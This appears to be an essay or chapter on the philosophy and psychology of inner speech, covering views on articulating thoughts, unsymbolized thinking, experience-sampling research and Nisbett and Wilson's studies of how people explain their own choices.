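According to the format view, people need inner speech to think consciously. The linguist Ray Jackendoff and the philosopher Jesse Prinz hold versions of this view, arguing that people are never conscious of concepts as such, only of things more like sights and sounds. Mental pictures can make some thoughts conscious, but it is hard to picture "if it rains next year". The imagined sound of a sentence can express that and almost any other thought. If this view is correct, thought may well include more than words, but anything in it besides words and images is unconscious.

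Martínez-Manrique and Vicente instead defend the activity view, according to which inner speech is just speaking silently. People use it for most of the things they use ordinary speech for. Athletes encourage themselves, and people who have just solved a problem may silently say "great!" for no purpose. In one of their examples, a man at a parking meter wonders in a few broken phrases whether to put in another coin, and settles on a coffee. They think he is already making the decision when the words appear, and that the words result from this process and may then help him decide.

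Their best argument concerns such fragments. Someone who silently says "the ball!" might mean that they have lost the ball, that a friend has lost it, or that it is still at home. The imagined sound is the same each time, so it can't determine which of these the person is thinking. On this account, that depends on what the person meant to say.

Martínez-Manrique and Vicente also object that hearing a sentence in our heads would only tell us what we are thinking, not explain how the thought itself becomes conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom they count as a defender of the format view, replies fairly persuasively that meaning and sound reach consciousness together. When we listen to a friend, we hear what the friend is saying and don't have to work it out from the noises. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente answer that nobody has explained how meaning and sound get joined. And if unsymbolized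 thinking really occurs, inner speech can't be necessary for conscious thought, though the case for unsymbolized thinking depends on how far we trust the people who report it.

Martínez-Manrique and Vicente go on to suggest how such thinking might work. Speaking begins with an intention to express something, and when people act, the brain predicts the results. Some of these predictions may be about the sound of the words and others about their content. If a person abandons a sentence early enough, they might be conscious of the predicted content without any words. This would fit the committee member who shakes their head before composing a sentence. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente admit that the idea is speculative. It also takes the thought itself for granted, because an intention to say that the parking will move to Mill Road already includes the thought that it will. At best they have explained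 how the thought becomes conscious, but not what it consists of.

If the format view is right, a transcript of someone's inner speech, with the images added, would contain all their conscious thinking. It might still omit what led them to their conclusion, which could be unconscious. If the activity view is right, reading the transcript would be like overhearing someone talk to themselves. The transcript would include encouragement and stray remarks, and the reader would often need to know what the person was doing to understand it.

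Suppose the committee member later writes, "I objected because the car park would move the parking to Mill Road." On all these views the sentence could be unfaithful, for instance if the real reason was a grudge against the developer. The views differ over what the sentence must match to be faithful. On the classical theory and Fodor's, there is an original in thought for the sentence to copy, but on Price's and Ryle's views there may be none.

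| View | What the sentence would have to match |
|---|---|
| Classical theory | The concepts the member had in view, provided that these also led to the objection |
| Price | What the member was ready to say and reject, including whether they would have dropped the objection if the parking problem went away |
| Ryle | What the member was trying to do, and what they would have gone on to say and do |
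| Murdoch | The member's experience of thinking it over, truthfully recalled; several descriptions might do |
| Fodor | The unconscious steps that led to the objection |
| Format view | The inner speech and images in which the member consciously thought it over, provided that these led to the objection |
| Activity view | The thought behind the objection, whether or not the member put it into inner speech |

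## Does finding the right words report a thought or finish making it?

The committee member found the sentence about Mill Road within seconds. Other thoughts take much longer to put into words, and they are a better test of whether there is already a finished thought for the words to match. The philosopher Alshanetsky concentrates on these hard cases in *Articulating a Thought* (2019). Articulating a thought means finding words that the thinker accepts as saying what they had in mind. Alshanetsky points out that people often do this to find out what they are thinking.

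One of his examples is someone at a seminar who is struck by an objection but can't say what it is. After a long time and several false starts, they write a sentence that they recognise as the objection they had all along. Suppose the speaker is arguing that public libraries should charge for loans, and cites a survey in which people finished more of the books they had bought than of the books they had borrowed. The participant feels at once that something is wrong. They try "poor people would stop coming", a reasonable objection but not the one they had. Much later they write, "People buy the books they most want to read, so the survey doesn't show that paying makes anyone read more," and recognise this as their original objection.

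### The puzzle

In a review of the book, Weiner (2020) gives Alshanetsky's puzzle as three claims, which come to this:

1. People can often put a thought they already have into words, though sometimes with difficulty.
2. To find the right words, they must first know what they are thinking.
3. They can't know what they are thinking until they find the right words.

If claims 2 and 3 are both true, the participant needs the knowledge to get the words and the words to get the knowledge, so they can never succeed.

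Whether finding the right words reports a thought or finishes making it is a puzzle only when the thought seems to be there before its words and the thinker can tell exactly what it is only by putting it into words. Neither condition holds for every thought. Someone who sees a cat may simply say "There's a cat", without first knowing that they were thinking it. A mathematician who thinks in pictures may know what a thought is without having words for it.

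Alshanetsky's puzzle resembles a much older one in Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would know he had found it. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, reads this as the challenge that people can neither propose the right definition nor recognise it. The seminar participant has the same two difficulties in finding the right sentence. But Alshanetsky's puzzle is narrower because it concerns only inquiry into one's own thoughts, while Meno's threatens inquiry in general.

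The narrower puzzle is in one way harder to solve. A detective can look for whoever left the fingerprints on a safe without knowing who it was, by comparing the prints with each suspect's. The participant can similarly look for "whatever struck me when the speaker mentioned the survey". That description picks out the right thought, but they can compare the sentence only with the thought itself, which they can't yet identify.

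### Was there a thought to find?

The simplest solution is to deny claim 1. Alshanetsky calls those who do so deflationists. They say that the participant had no finished objection when the survey came up and formed one while searching for words. This certainly happens sometimes. In *Thoughts into words* (2020), Alshanetsky grants that speaking or writing often exposes gaps in an idea, and that people may then be making up their minds rather than reporting a thought they already had.

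A moderate deflationist compares the first thought to a plan whose details come later. The participant starts with a short list of requirements, such as that the sentence must be an objection and concern the survey, and stops when a sentence meets them. A radical deflationist says there were no fixed requirements, and that the participant began a project of thinking and accepted a sentence either by free choice or because the thinking had reached a natural stopping point.

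According to Weiner, Alshanetsky replies that people are more selective than this. While searching for words, the participant might think of "the survey asked too few people". This is an objection to the survey and would suit the discussion, yet they may reject it as a different point from the one they had. If they only wanted a sentence that met the requirements, they would have accepted it.

This argument works well against a short list but less well against a long one, because the participant may have had requirements they couldn't state, such as that the objection should have something to do with why people buy books. A deflationist who says this is quite close to Alshanetsky's own view. They still disagree about whether the unstated requirements were enough to determine a single thought. Rejecting wrong sentences can't show that they were, just as rejecting "Bowles" doesn't show that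 "Spalding" is already in mind.

Mathematicians' experiences fit either view. *Thoughts into words* quotes the geometer William Thurston on the "huge expansion factor" between how he encoded an idea for himself and what he could convey to others. He may have had the whole argument in compressed form and only needed to unpack it. But the expansion could also come from filling in an outline, which may well require inventing a step that the outline skipped.

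Some philosophers go further than the deflationists and apply the point to verbal thinking in general. In *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, Frankfort (2024) argues that speaking, aloud or silently, helps to fix what the thought is, so it makes no sense to suppose that the thought was in the thinker's head beforehand. He then has to explain what the participant was responding to when they rejected the first few sentences. Part of his answer is that an intention guides the speaking from start to finish, but an intention specific enough to do this would already include the thought, as the committee member's did.

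### Recognising a thought like a colour

Alshanetsky also considers several ways in which the thought could already exist and people could have reasons for accepting or rejecting words for it. They might know a few facts about the thought and infer the rest, but he answers that this is how people reconstruct a thought they have forgotten. They might have known the wording all along and need only a reminder, but that better describes somebody rephrasing a point they have made before. Or an unconscious process might compare the words with the thought and produce a feeling of fit, which then serves as the reason. He rejects this too, because he thinks most of these reactions aren't based on reasons at all.

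He compares them to recognising a colour. Someone looking at a dark red can say that it is dark and that they own a shirt in the same shade. They may also be able to pick that shade out later from other dark reds that fit the same description, without reasoning from anything they could state. On his view, people similarly store a "signature" of a thought that lets them recognise it when they meet it again in words, so they know implicitly what they are thinking before they know it explicitly.

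This lets him reject claim 2. The participant doesn't need explicit knowledge of the thought to find the words, because a partly unconscious process supplies them. The participant begins by consciously trying out phrases in the hope of setting that process off. Once it starts, the sentence comes fairly freely. Alshanetsky compares this to expressing an emotion. Someone who smashes a vase in anger hasn't worked out that smashing it would express the anger best. He adds that articulation, unlike smashing a vase, takes attention and care.

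Reasoning plays a secondary role in finding the right words. A thought can strike someone as true, alarming, hopeful or silly before they can say what it is. Alshanetsky (2019) argues in *Reasoning with Unarticulated Thoughts* that people reject wordings that wouldn't support that attitude. For example, if someone felt that a speaker had made a mistake, "the survey was very thorough" can't be what they had in mind.

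This filter narrows the search but could mislead, because it favours sentences that would justify the attitude, whether or not they describe what produced it. Suppose the participant thought the speaker was wrong mainly because the speaker was smug. "The speaker is smug" doesn't support the attitude, since smug people are often right, so the participant may pass over it and keep looking until they find a sound objection to the survey. That objection would make the record more plausible but less faithful.

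Weiner raises a different problem for Alshanetsky, who needs the original thought to be fully definite and yet impossible to put into words at the time. When a thought is clearly definite, the thinker usually has words for it already, as when someone knows "The cat jumps" and is looking for the French. And some accepted wordings plainly go beyond the original thought. Weiner imagines learning a formal system and finding in it a precise statement of an old, half-formed idea. He can't have had the system in mind before he learned it. The participant might similarly take a statistics course, come across the term "selection bias", and feel that this was exactly the point. It may be the same point, but the course has probably added something to it. Weiner worries that the wording may add to the original thought in all the hard cases.

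In *Thinking and Speaking* (2022), in the philosophy journal *Stance*, Gaddam objects that if an unconscious process has already built a version of the thought fit for words, saying it seems unnecessary. Alshanetsky can answer that an unconscious version is no use to somebody who wants to know what they think. Gaddam's objection that the signature explains little is stronger. He quotes Alshanetsky, who calls implicit knowledge a "placeholder" for whatever allows people to recognise the right words. Most of the explanation is therefore still missing, as it was with Price's felt readiness.

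Gaddam prefers a version of radical deflationism. He compares working on a hard problem to keeping a computer file open at the back of the mind, adding to it, deleting from it and saving it now and then. A student accepts a teacher's version of the student's objection because it fits the direction the file is taking at that moment. If the file later changes direction, the student may decide that the teacher hadn't captured the objection after all.

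People do change their minds in this way, but the later verdict is no more reliable than the earlier one. If the student's thinking has changed, the teacher's words may have fitted the first thought and fail to fit only the new one. Gaddam also still needs to explain what gives the file its direction before it contains any words.

### A jumble in the wrong format

Salje (2025), in *Saying What One Thinks*, takes a position between these two. She thinks articulation both reveals something already in the mind and creates the thought in a new form.

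In Salje's example, a shopper suddenly has a thought that makes them sad, but can't say what it is. It has something to do with a friend who was joking that morning about the strains of her job. The shopper wonders if they are getting bored with that conversation, which is close but not right. Then they remember a look the friend gave them as they parted, which went on a little too long. Now they have it: the friend is deeply unhappy at work, and won't do anything about it because she can't see that this is worse than an ordinary grumble. The shopper feels sad for her, and relieved to have found the words.

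Salje says that a shortage of vocabulary can't explain the delay, because the final sentence contains no unusual words. She also rejects a momentary lapse in the brain as the cause, since the shopper recovers the thought by working at it. She thinks the thought first arrived as a jumble of associated contents, which isn't the right format for a sentence, and the shopper has to work on it in words to put it into that format.

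In *Composing Thoughts*, a paper on why free speech should cover music and pictures, Salje and Simpson (2024) argue for a view of this kind. If thoughts already had the structure of sentences, they say, people should be able to voice them without much change, and it would be hard to see why talking helps people work out difficult ideas. The argument has some force, but a follower of Fodor could reply that sentences in the language of thought are unconscious, so translating them might be hard work and the thinker might still learn something new from it.

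Salje and Simpson add that words can be too precise for some thoughts. Their examples are Picasso's *Guernica* and Shostakovich's Tenth Symphony, which on one interpretation expresses a vague kind of hope. The sentence "Hope can endure, even in bad times" makes a claim that could be true or false, but Shostakovich needn't have had any such claim in mind. Similarly, if the shopper in the supermarket felt only a vague unease about the friend, a sentence with "because" in it is more precise than the thought was.

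The jumble is a better explanation of why finding words takes effort than of why one sentence seems right. The same look, jokes and memories could have led the shopper to "she wanted to tell me something, and I didn't give her the chance". That sentence would also explain the sadness, and the shopper might have felt the same relief on finding it.

### Telling yourself what you already think

Some people surely know what they think before saying it to themselves, which makes it odd that they say it. In *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?* (2026), Jorba uses the example of someone who says silently, "I think I will read the Odyssey this summer." If they already knew this, they seem to have told themselves nothing new. If they didn't, it is unclear how they could have intended to say it.

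One answer is that people learn what they think by interpreting their inner speech, much as they interpret other people's remarks. Deamer (2020) leans toward this view in *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?*, arguing that people are largely blind to their own minds, so talking to themselves can inform them. Jorba objects that some conscious thoughts are visual, and that some people report little or no inner speech but presumably still know what they are thinking. Wilkinson (2021) objects to the idea that people listen in on their inner speech. He argues that they knowingly produce it, so they know what they are saying because they are the ones saying it. The linguist Bart Geurts thinks instead that people talk to themselves mainly to commit themselves, as in a promise. His account fits the self-talk in the Odyssey but is less convincing for questions people ask themselves.

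Jorba suggests that a person can have a definite thought without words, know what it is, and still gain by putting it into words. They come to know it in a different way, as people do when they name an emotion they are already feeling. They can also use the thought in new ways once it is in words. The reader can write "Odyssey" on a list, for example, or notice that they said the same thing last summer.

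She doesn't claim that this always happens. Some thoughts may never be put into words, and others may form only as the person says them. Where she is right, the sentence can be a faithful report, because only the choice of words and their imagined sound are new. But her proposal depends on unsymbolized thinking, and it fits the Odyssey better than the seminar, where the participant didn't know what the objection was.

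### When the sentence became true

Suppose the participant tells a friend that evening, "I thought the speaker was wrong because people buy the books they most want to read." This is a true account of what they think now. It may also describe what struck them during the talk, if Alshanetsky is right, but if the deflationists are right, they didn't have that reason until later. On Salje's view, the participant may have had the materials for that reason during the talk, such as a memory of their own unread library books, but may not yet have connected them.

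A finished sentence can therefore state the writer's present view correctly but misdescribe the earlier one. The essayist Paul Graham (2022) says that he thinks of half the ideas in an essay while writing it. His essays are thus an exception to what he describes as the convention that a published text gives what its author thought before writing it. The figure is only his impression, but if it is roughly right, his essays are good evidence of what he believed when he finished them and poor evidence of what he believed a month earlier.

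How much this matters depends on when the participant reached the conclusion. If they had already dismissed the speaker's argument during the talk, a reason they put together afterwards can't have been why they dismissed it. But if they only suspected a mistake then, and made up their mind on reading their own sentence, the words were part of the reasoning. In that case, "I rejected it because people buy the books they most want to read" is faithful even if the thought was new. Forming a thought by writing it down makes the record inaccurate only when the writer claims to have had the thought earlier than they did.

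### What "that's it" is evidence of

The participant would probably say they know this is the objection they already had because it felt right when they found it. That feeling is sometimes good evidence. People often have it when they suddenly remember a forgotten name, and a friend can confirm that the name is right. The feeling is also more selective than general satisfaction. The participant didn't have it about "poor people would stop coming", even though the audience might have preferred that objection.

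But a participant's feeling that a sentence matches their thought may be wrong, just as paint chosen from memory to match a wall can look right in the shop and wrong at home. The buyer can check the paint against the wall, but the participant can't compare the sentence with the original thought, so they may never discover the mistake.

Relief could also come from having found words at all. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, whom Salje and Simpson quote, described a person who feels some disturbance without knowing what it is, and who stops feeling oppressed by expressing it. The shopper's relief fits this description, and would be just as natural if the sentence had turned a vague worry into a clear one.

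An experiment suggests that people can accept words that don't match what they meant, even when the meaning is simple. In *Speakers' Acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange Indicates That We Use Auditory Feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) had people name colours aloud and secretly made them hear themselves say a different word. When the timing was ideal, speakers missed about two thirds of these switches. Lind and colleagues concluded that people's sense of what they have said depends heavily on inference, and that speakers use the sound of their own voice to help determine what they meant.

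The experiment differs from the seminar because the participants were naming colours one after another, and failing to notice a wrong word is different from searching for the right one and feeling sure of it. Still, they had a clear target, the colour in front of them, and many missed the switch. Someone trying to put a half-formed objection into words has a less clear target to check them against.

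A fairer test would use thoughts that people have already put into words once. Alshanetsky (2019), in the book's *Conclusion*, observes that a person can articulate a thought, lose the words, and have to struggle for them again in an exam or a job interview. If the seminar participant had written the objection down and later forgotten the wording, they could try to articulate it again, wait for the feeling, and compare the new sentence with the old note. Frequent mismatches would be strong evidence against the feeling's reliability, while frequent matches would support it only for recovering thoughts that already had words. The participant at the seminar was trying to put a thought into words for the first time.

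## Is there experimental evidence that people think without words?

Jorba's proposal about self-talk and the dispute over whether conscious thinking needs inner speech both depend on whether unsymbolized thinking happens. Psychologists have been looking for it since 1901, mostly by asking people what was in their minds.

Someone who works out 17 × 24 and says that no words went through their head may be right that they noticed none. But words such as "four eighty" could have gone by too faintly to notice, or been unconscious. Even if there were words, the person may not have needed them to get the answer. Evidence that people noticed no words is fairly easy to collect, but psychologists need more than the person's own account to show that there were no words or that thinking didn't need them.

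### The Würzburg experiments

Early experimental psychologists mostly believed that people think in mental images. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* explains, they counted the silent words of inner speech as images too, so a thought without images would also have been one without words.

In 1901 Mayer and Orth, two students of Oswald Külpe at Würzburg in Germany, ran a word association experiment. They asked people to report everything that passed through their minds between hearing a word and responding with another. The observers, as psychologists then called participants, often reported something that was clearly neither an image nor an act of will. When Mayer heard "metre", for example, he had an experience he couldn't describe any further, and then said "trochee", the name of a metrical foot.

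Such reports soon became common at Würzburg. By 1907 Karl Bühler was giving observers cryptic sentences to interpret, such as "Thinking is so extraordinarily difficult that many prefer to judge." He then asked what had gone through their minds before they answered, and they described thoughts that seemed to involve no images.

The task was well chosen, because people have to think before they can explain a sentence like that. The choice of observers was much worse. Mayer and Orth were two of the four observers in their own experiment, and Bühler's observer was often Professor Külpe. Psychologists at the time thought experts would give more consistent reports, but most psychologists would now worry that the experts knew which results would be interesting.

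Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first psychological laboratory, objected to the method for a different reason. Bühler's observers had to finish interpreting the sentence and then describe thoughts that were already over, whereas Wundt's made simple reports immediately, such as whether one tone was higher than another. Wundt called Bühler's studies "counterfeit experiments" and argued that this procedure left the observers open to suggestion.

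Edward Titchener, a former student of Wundt's who taught at Cornell, accepted the method but not the results. He thought the Würzburg observers were describing what their experiences were about rather than the experiences themselves. He compared this to the mistake of looking at a rectangular table top from an angle and saying that one experiences a rectangle, although the shape that reaches the eye is a trapezium. In similar experiments, Titchener and his graduate students, who had trained themselves to avoid this mistake, reported fleeting images and slight bodily sensations but no imageless thoughts.

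This does not clearly refute the Würzburg results, because the Cornell observers were no more impartial than the Würzburg ones. Titchener had unusually vivid imagery, and pictured even the concept of meaning as the "blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop". He also trained his observers to treat "I just thought of it" as a mistake, which would make such reports rare whatever they experienced.

Another experiment from Titchener's laboratory casts doubt on how well anyone can judge such things. In 1910 his student C. W. Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana on a screen, and secretly projected a faint patch of the right shape and colour. Nobody, including Titchener's trained observers, realised that they were seeing anything real, except on a couple of occasions when someone mishandled the projector. Some were surprised that the banana they thought they were imagining was upright.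 A later researcher, Segal, could reproduce the effect only after getting people to relax, so it is less general than it first appeared. But if trained observers can mistake a real picture for an imaginary one, it is hard to rely on their judgement about whether they had a much fainter mental image.

The two laboratories never settled the matter. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, cite an earlier review of the reports, which concluded that observers in both laboratories had mostly described the same experience but the psychologists had interpreted it differently. If that is right, the observers largely agreed that they hadn't noticed clear words or images, while the psychologists disagreed about whether very faint ones were there. Asking people to look harder couldn't settle that. The dispute helped to discredit introspection, though *Introspection and the Würzburg School*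 attributes this more to other causes, including the school's disappearance soon after its leading members died or separated.

### Interrupting people at random

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling, which avoids some of these problems. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments during their ordinary day, and they write notes on what they were experiencing just before each beep. They collect about six samples in a day, discuss them with an interviewer within 24 hours, and repeat the process over several days. The participants are usually not psychologists, and they start their notes within a few seconds of the beep, which partly answers Wundt's objections.

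One participant, whom Hurlburt and Akhter call Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up that afternoon in his car or his pickup truck. The thought was specific, but she reported no words for it and no picture of Julio or either vehicle.

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, collected ten samples from each of 30 students. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2015), in *What goes on in the resting-state?*, studied only five people, but first trained them in everyday life and then collected 36 samples from each while they lay in a brain scanner with no task to do. The table gives the average share of samples, with the lowest and highest individual figures in brackets.

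| Group | Inner speech | Unsymbolized thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 students in everyday life | 26% (0–75%) | 22% (0–80%) |
| Five people in everyday life | 18% (8–39%) | 9% (0–25%) |
| The same five in the scanner | 29% (14–53%) | 20% (3–39%) |

The students differed widely. Eight of the 30 had no unsymbolized thinking in any of their ten samples. But with so few samples, someone who thought this way 15% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of showing none.

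A moment without words isn't necessarily a moment of wordless thinking. About 32% of the 180 samples from the scanner contained words of any kind, but many of the others contained no thinking. People were often just noticing something, such as the bluish light on their knuckles.

One of the five, whom Hurlburt and colleagues call Jane, believed that she talked to herself nearly all the time. She estimated 90% on one questionnaire and 95% on another about a short session in the scanner. When the researchers sampled her experience, they found words in 14% of her everyday samples and 25% of her scanner samples. They counted generously, including words she only heard in her mind, hints of words, and one occasion when she imagined growling like a wolf. Unsymbolized thinking occurred in 25% of her everyday samples and 39% of her scanner samples.

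The everyday figures come from only about a dozen samples, but that can't explain such a large gap. Jane is not unusual, either. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as sampling did. One of the two methods must be badly wrong, and it is probably the questionnaires, because they ask people to estimate a percentage from memory. After the sampling, Jane filled in the second questionnaire again and answered 22.5%. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because she had already had 13 interviews about her inner experience.

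### Do the interviews shape the answers?

Those interviews are the main reason for caution. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, says that participants may take up to 30 minutes to describe a one-second experience. He takes this as a sign that the experience is rich and hard to put into words, but it also gives an interviewer a lot of time to influence the description.

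Hurlburt and Akhter print part of an interview with a woman they call Evelyn. When the beeper went off, she was watching an advertisement for the internet provider NetZero and wondering how its price compared with Cox Cable's. The interviewer asks whether this was in words, and later remarks that people can think in words, without words or in pictures. Evelyn replies that she was "just thinking about it" and not thinking in pictures. She never quite says in the printed extract that there were no words. Hurlburt and Akhter infer this partly from her helpless manner and partly from her changing wording, since people reporting inner speech usually become confident about the exact words.

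Evelyn's descriptions differ slightly in meaning, although Hurlburt and Akhter say that the meaning stays the same each time. She first wonders "how much cheaper" NetZero is, which assumes that it is cheaper, but later wonders "if this is actually cheaper", which leaves that open. Either some of her descriptions are slightly wrong or the thought was less definite than they believe. Anyone using her words as a record would need to know which, because only the first version shows that she had already decided NetZero was cheaper.

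Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an interviewer could lead participants toward unsymbolized thinking, and that Hurlburt and his colleagues have carried out most of the studies. As safeguards, the researchers in the scanner study discarded the first day's samples and had at least two people judge independently what each sample contained. But the judges had all been at the interview, so they would have shared any bias that arose there.

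The variety of the reports is more reassuring, because an interviewer who simply pushed everyone toward wordless thoughts would be unlikely to get such a mixture. In *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?*, Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2017) describe three kinds of sample from a woman they call Susan. In one she silently said "Wish I looked like that standing", and knew the exact words and their ironic tone. In another she was saying something like "they do look like monkeys", but the words were more implied than present. In a third she wondered without words whether she and her best friend would stay close. She was also picturing her friend's face at the time, and that image could have carried the part of the thought about her friend, but not the question about the future.

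### Did they really observe these thoughts?

Peter Carruthers makes a more basic objection, that people know their own thoughts only by interpreting evidence from the senses, including imagined sights and sounds, much as they interpret other people. On this view, someone who reports a thought without words or images must be confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account made up after the fact.

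Hurlburt and Akhter quote Carruthers's discussion of Diane, who was looking at a box of breakfast cereal in a supermarket when the beeper went off. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that she rarely ate breakfast and that the cereal was expensive. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew her habits and saw her looking at the price could have guessed the same. He thinks Diane made this guess herself, so quickly that she mistook it for an observation. People do make such guesses when they explain their choices, but Diane was describing a thought.

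Hurlburt and Akhter reply that the argument from confabulation would also discredit reports of inner speech. They add that many participants find wordless thought hard to believe in and become uncomfortable when they report it, whereas people making up a story would presumably choose one they found plausible. New participants do sometimes invent inner speech, then withdraw it when they learn to observe more carefully, so confabulation may make unsymbolized thinking seem rarer than it is.

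This is a good reply, but Carruthers could answer that Diane guessed only what she was thinking about. When the interviewer asked about words, she looked for some, found none and honestly said so. Her discomfort would then come from having to defend a thought she had inferred and couldn't describe.

Carruthers has more difficulty explaining thoughts that nobody could guess from the situation. Jane was lying in the scanner, looking at the reflection of a writing tablet, when she thought that she ought to email a kindergarten about volunteering. The only words she reported were "Oh yeah!", and neither they nor the tablet suggests a kindergarten. Carruthers could say that an unconscious process supplied the idea, but then she must have learned what she was thinking through that process, not by interpreting what she could see and hear.

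Carruthers also accepts that people often think without words or images, and denies only that such thoughts are conscious. If he is right, Diane may well have been weighing up the price without words, but her report of it would be a guess and might be wrong.

Hurlburt and Akhter claim only that people experience thinking without noticing any symbols. They accept that all thinking might be in words at some level below awareness. So even a perfectly accurate report from Abigail wouldn't show that no words were there. She might have been thinking in Fodor's unconscious code without being able to tell.

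Martínez-Manrique and Vicente suggested that a wordless thought is the predicted content of an abandoned attempt to speak. Gregory (2018), in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, objects that people can predict only events, and the content of a thought isn't an event. Saying something is an event, but a person who predicts saying something should be aware of something being said. One of Hurlburt's participants, Benito, was watching two men carry bricks and wondering whether they would drop them, and he didn't report any sense of saying so. Gregory's objection to their account seems right, and Martínez-Manrique and Vicente would need to explain how a prediction about speaking can leave Benito aware only of the men and the bricks. Benito's report could still be accurate even if nobody can yet explain it.

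### Can people reason when words are unavailable?

One way to test whether thinking needs words is to have people repeat a word while they work on a problem, which interferes with inner speech. Any second task is distracting, so Alderson-Day and Fernyhough recommend a comparison in which people tap out a pattern instead. If repeating a word hurts performance more than tapping does, inner speech was probably helping.

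Inner speech seems to help with some problems. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (Alexander, Hedrick and Stark, 2024) cites a study in which young adults became worse at solving problems when researchers interrupted their inner speech. But people who do worse without inner speech can still think without it. Interrupting inner speech, for example by having someone repeat a word, also doesn't take away their language, so these experiments can't show what thinking would be like without language.

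Aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, comes closer to a test of thought without words. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor lost nearly all her inner speech for a time after a stroke, and later wrote of the "dramatic silence" in her head. Her description suggests she was still aware of a good deal, though she could write it only after her words came back.

People who have trouble speaking may still have plenty of inner speech. Alexander and colleagues asked 23 adults with long-term aphasia about their inner speech at 30 moments over three weeks, and the participants reported it more than 78% of the time. That is three times the figure for Hurlburt's students, perhaps partly because the researchers asked about inner speech directly. None of the participants had severe aphasia. Four had moderate aphasia, twelve had mild aphasia, and seven scored high enough on the language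 test to be classed as having latent aphasia or none. The results therefore reveal little about thinking without language, but they are a reason not to assume that a person who can't say a word doesn't have it in mind.

Severe cases are more informative. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the brain. They had severe problems with grammar and some difficulty even with number words, but all three could still do basic arithmetic, including problems with brackets, which required working out the structure before calculating.

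This is strong evidence that an adult can do sums without being able to form a sentence about them. But the men worked with written digits, so it isn't evidence of thinking without symbols. They had also learned arithmetic long before their strokes, probably from a teacher who explained it in words, so language may be needed to learn such skills even if it isn't needed to use them.

Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that people can think without words. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located each person's language regions by comparing brain activity while they read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. When the same people did other tasks, including arithmetic and holding information in memory, those regions responded little or not at all. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and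 Gibson (2024) have since used evidence from scans and aphasia to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought.

Low activity in a language region doesn't prove that there was no inner speech. Alexander and colleagues describe a scanner study by Hurlburt's group that compared inner speech produced on demand with spontaneous inner speech. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area involved in producing language, rose when people spoke silently on demand but didn't change significantly when they did so spontaneously. People doing arithmetic in a scanner could therefore say a few words to themselves without much sign of it in that area.

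The men with aphasia are better evidence on this point, since their damaged language systems are very unlikely to have done the arithmetic. But their results show only that people can do such sums without sentences. Someone with no brain damage who works out 17 × 24 may still rely on silently repeating an intermediate result, such as "four eighty", whether or not they remember doing so afterwards.

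## How accurately do people say how they reached a conclusion?

Someone who works out 17 × 24 can usually say that they rounded 17 up to 20, though they may forget muttering "four eighty". People are just as willing to explain why they took a job or disliked a film, and listeners mostly believe them. Psychologists have tested such explanations by exposing people to a known influence and then asking what influenced them.

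### Four pairs of identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. In a shop, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

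Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered. They suggested that people might have kept to a shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing. Whatever the explanation, nobody can have preferred a pair because its knit was finer, since the pairs were identical.

The result is weaker evidence about any one person, because the effect shows up only across the group. For example, someone who chose the pair on the far left was probably correct to deny favouring the right. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

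Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the students later had to name a detergent, those who had learned this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such questions, learning the relevant pair raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

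That reason may well be true. About half of the students who gave a target answer would presumably have given it anyway, and for the rest, the word pair may have only added slightly to the effect of a brand's familiarity. If so, their explanations were incomplete but not false. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports look like guesses. For some target words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

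### Two cords and a hint

The psychologist Norman Maier had run a similar test in 1931, using a problem that took some thought. As Nisbett and Wilson recount, Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and other objects, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to find a different way.

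The last solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other cord. Most people couldn't find this on their own. Once someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords moving. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

Maier immediately asked them how they had got the idea. One said, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. The planted-hint tests for language models have a similar design.

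Maier also showed some people a second hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. He had found that this second hint didn't help at all. All of these people said that the twirled weight had helped and that the moving cord hadn't. They were wrong, though their belief was reasonable, since the solution does involve a weight on a cord.

### Working out a likely cause

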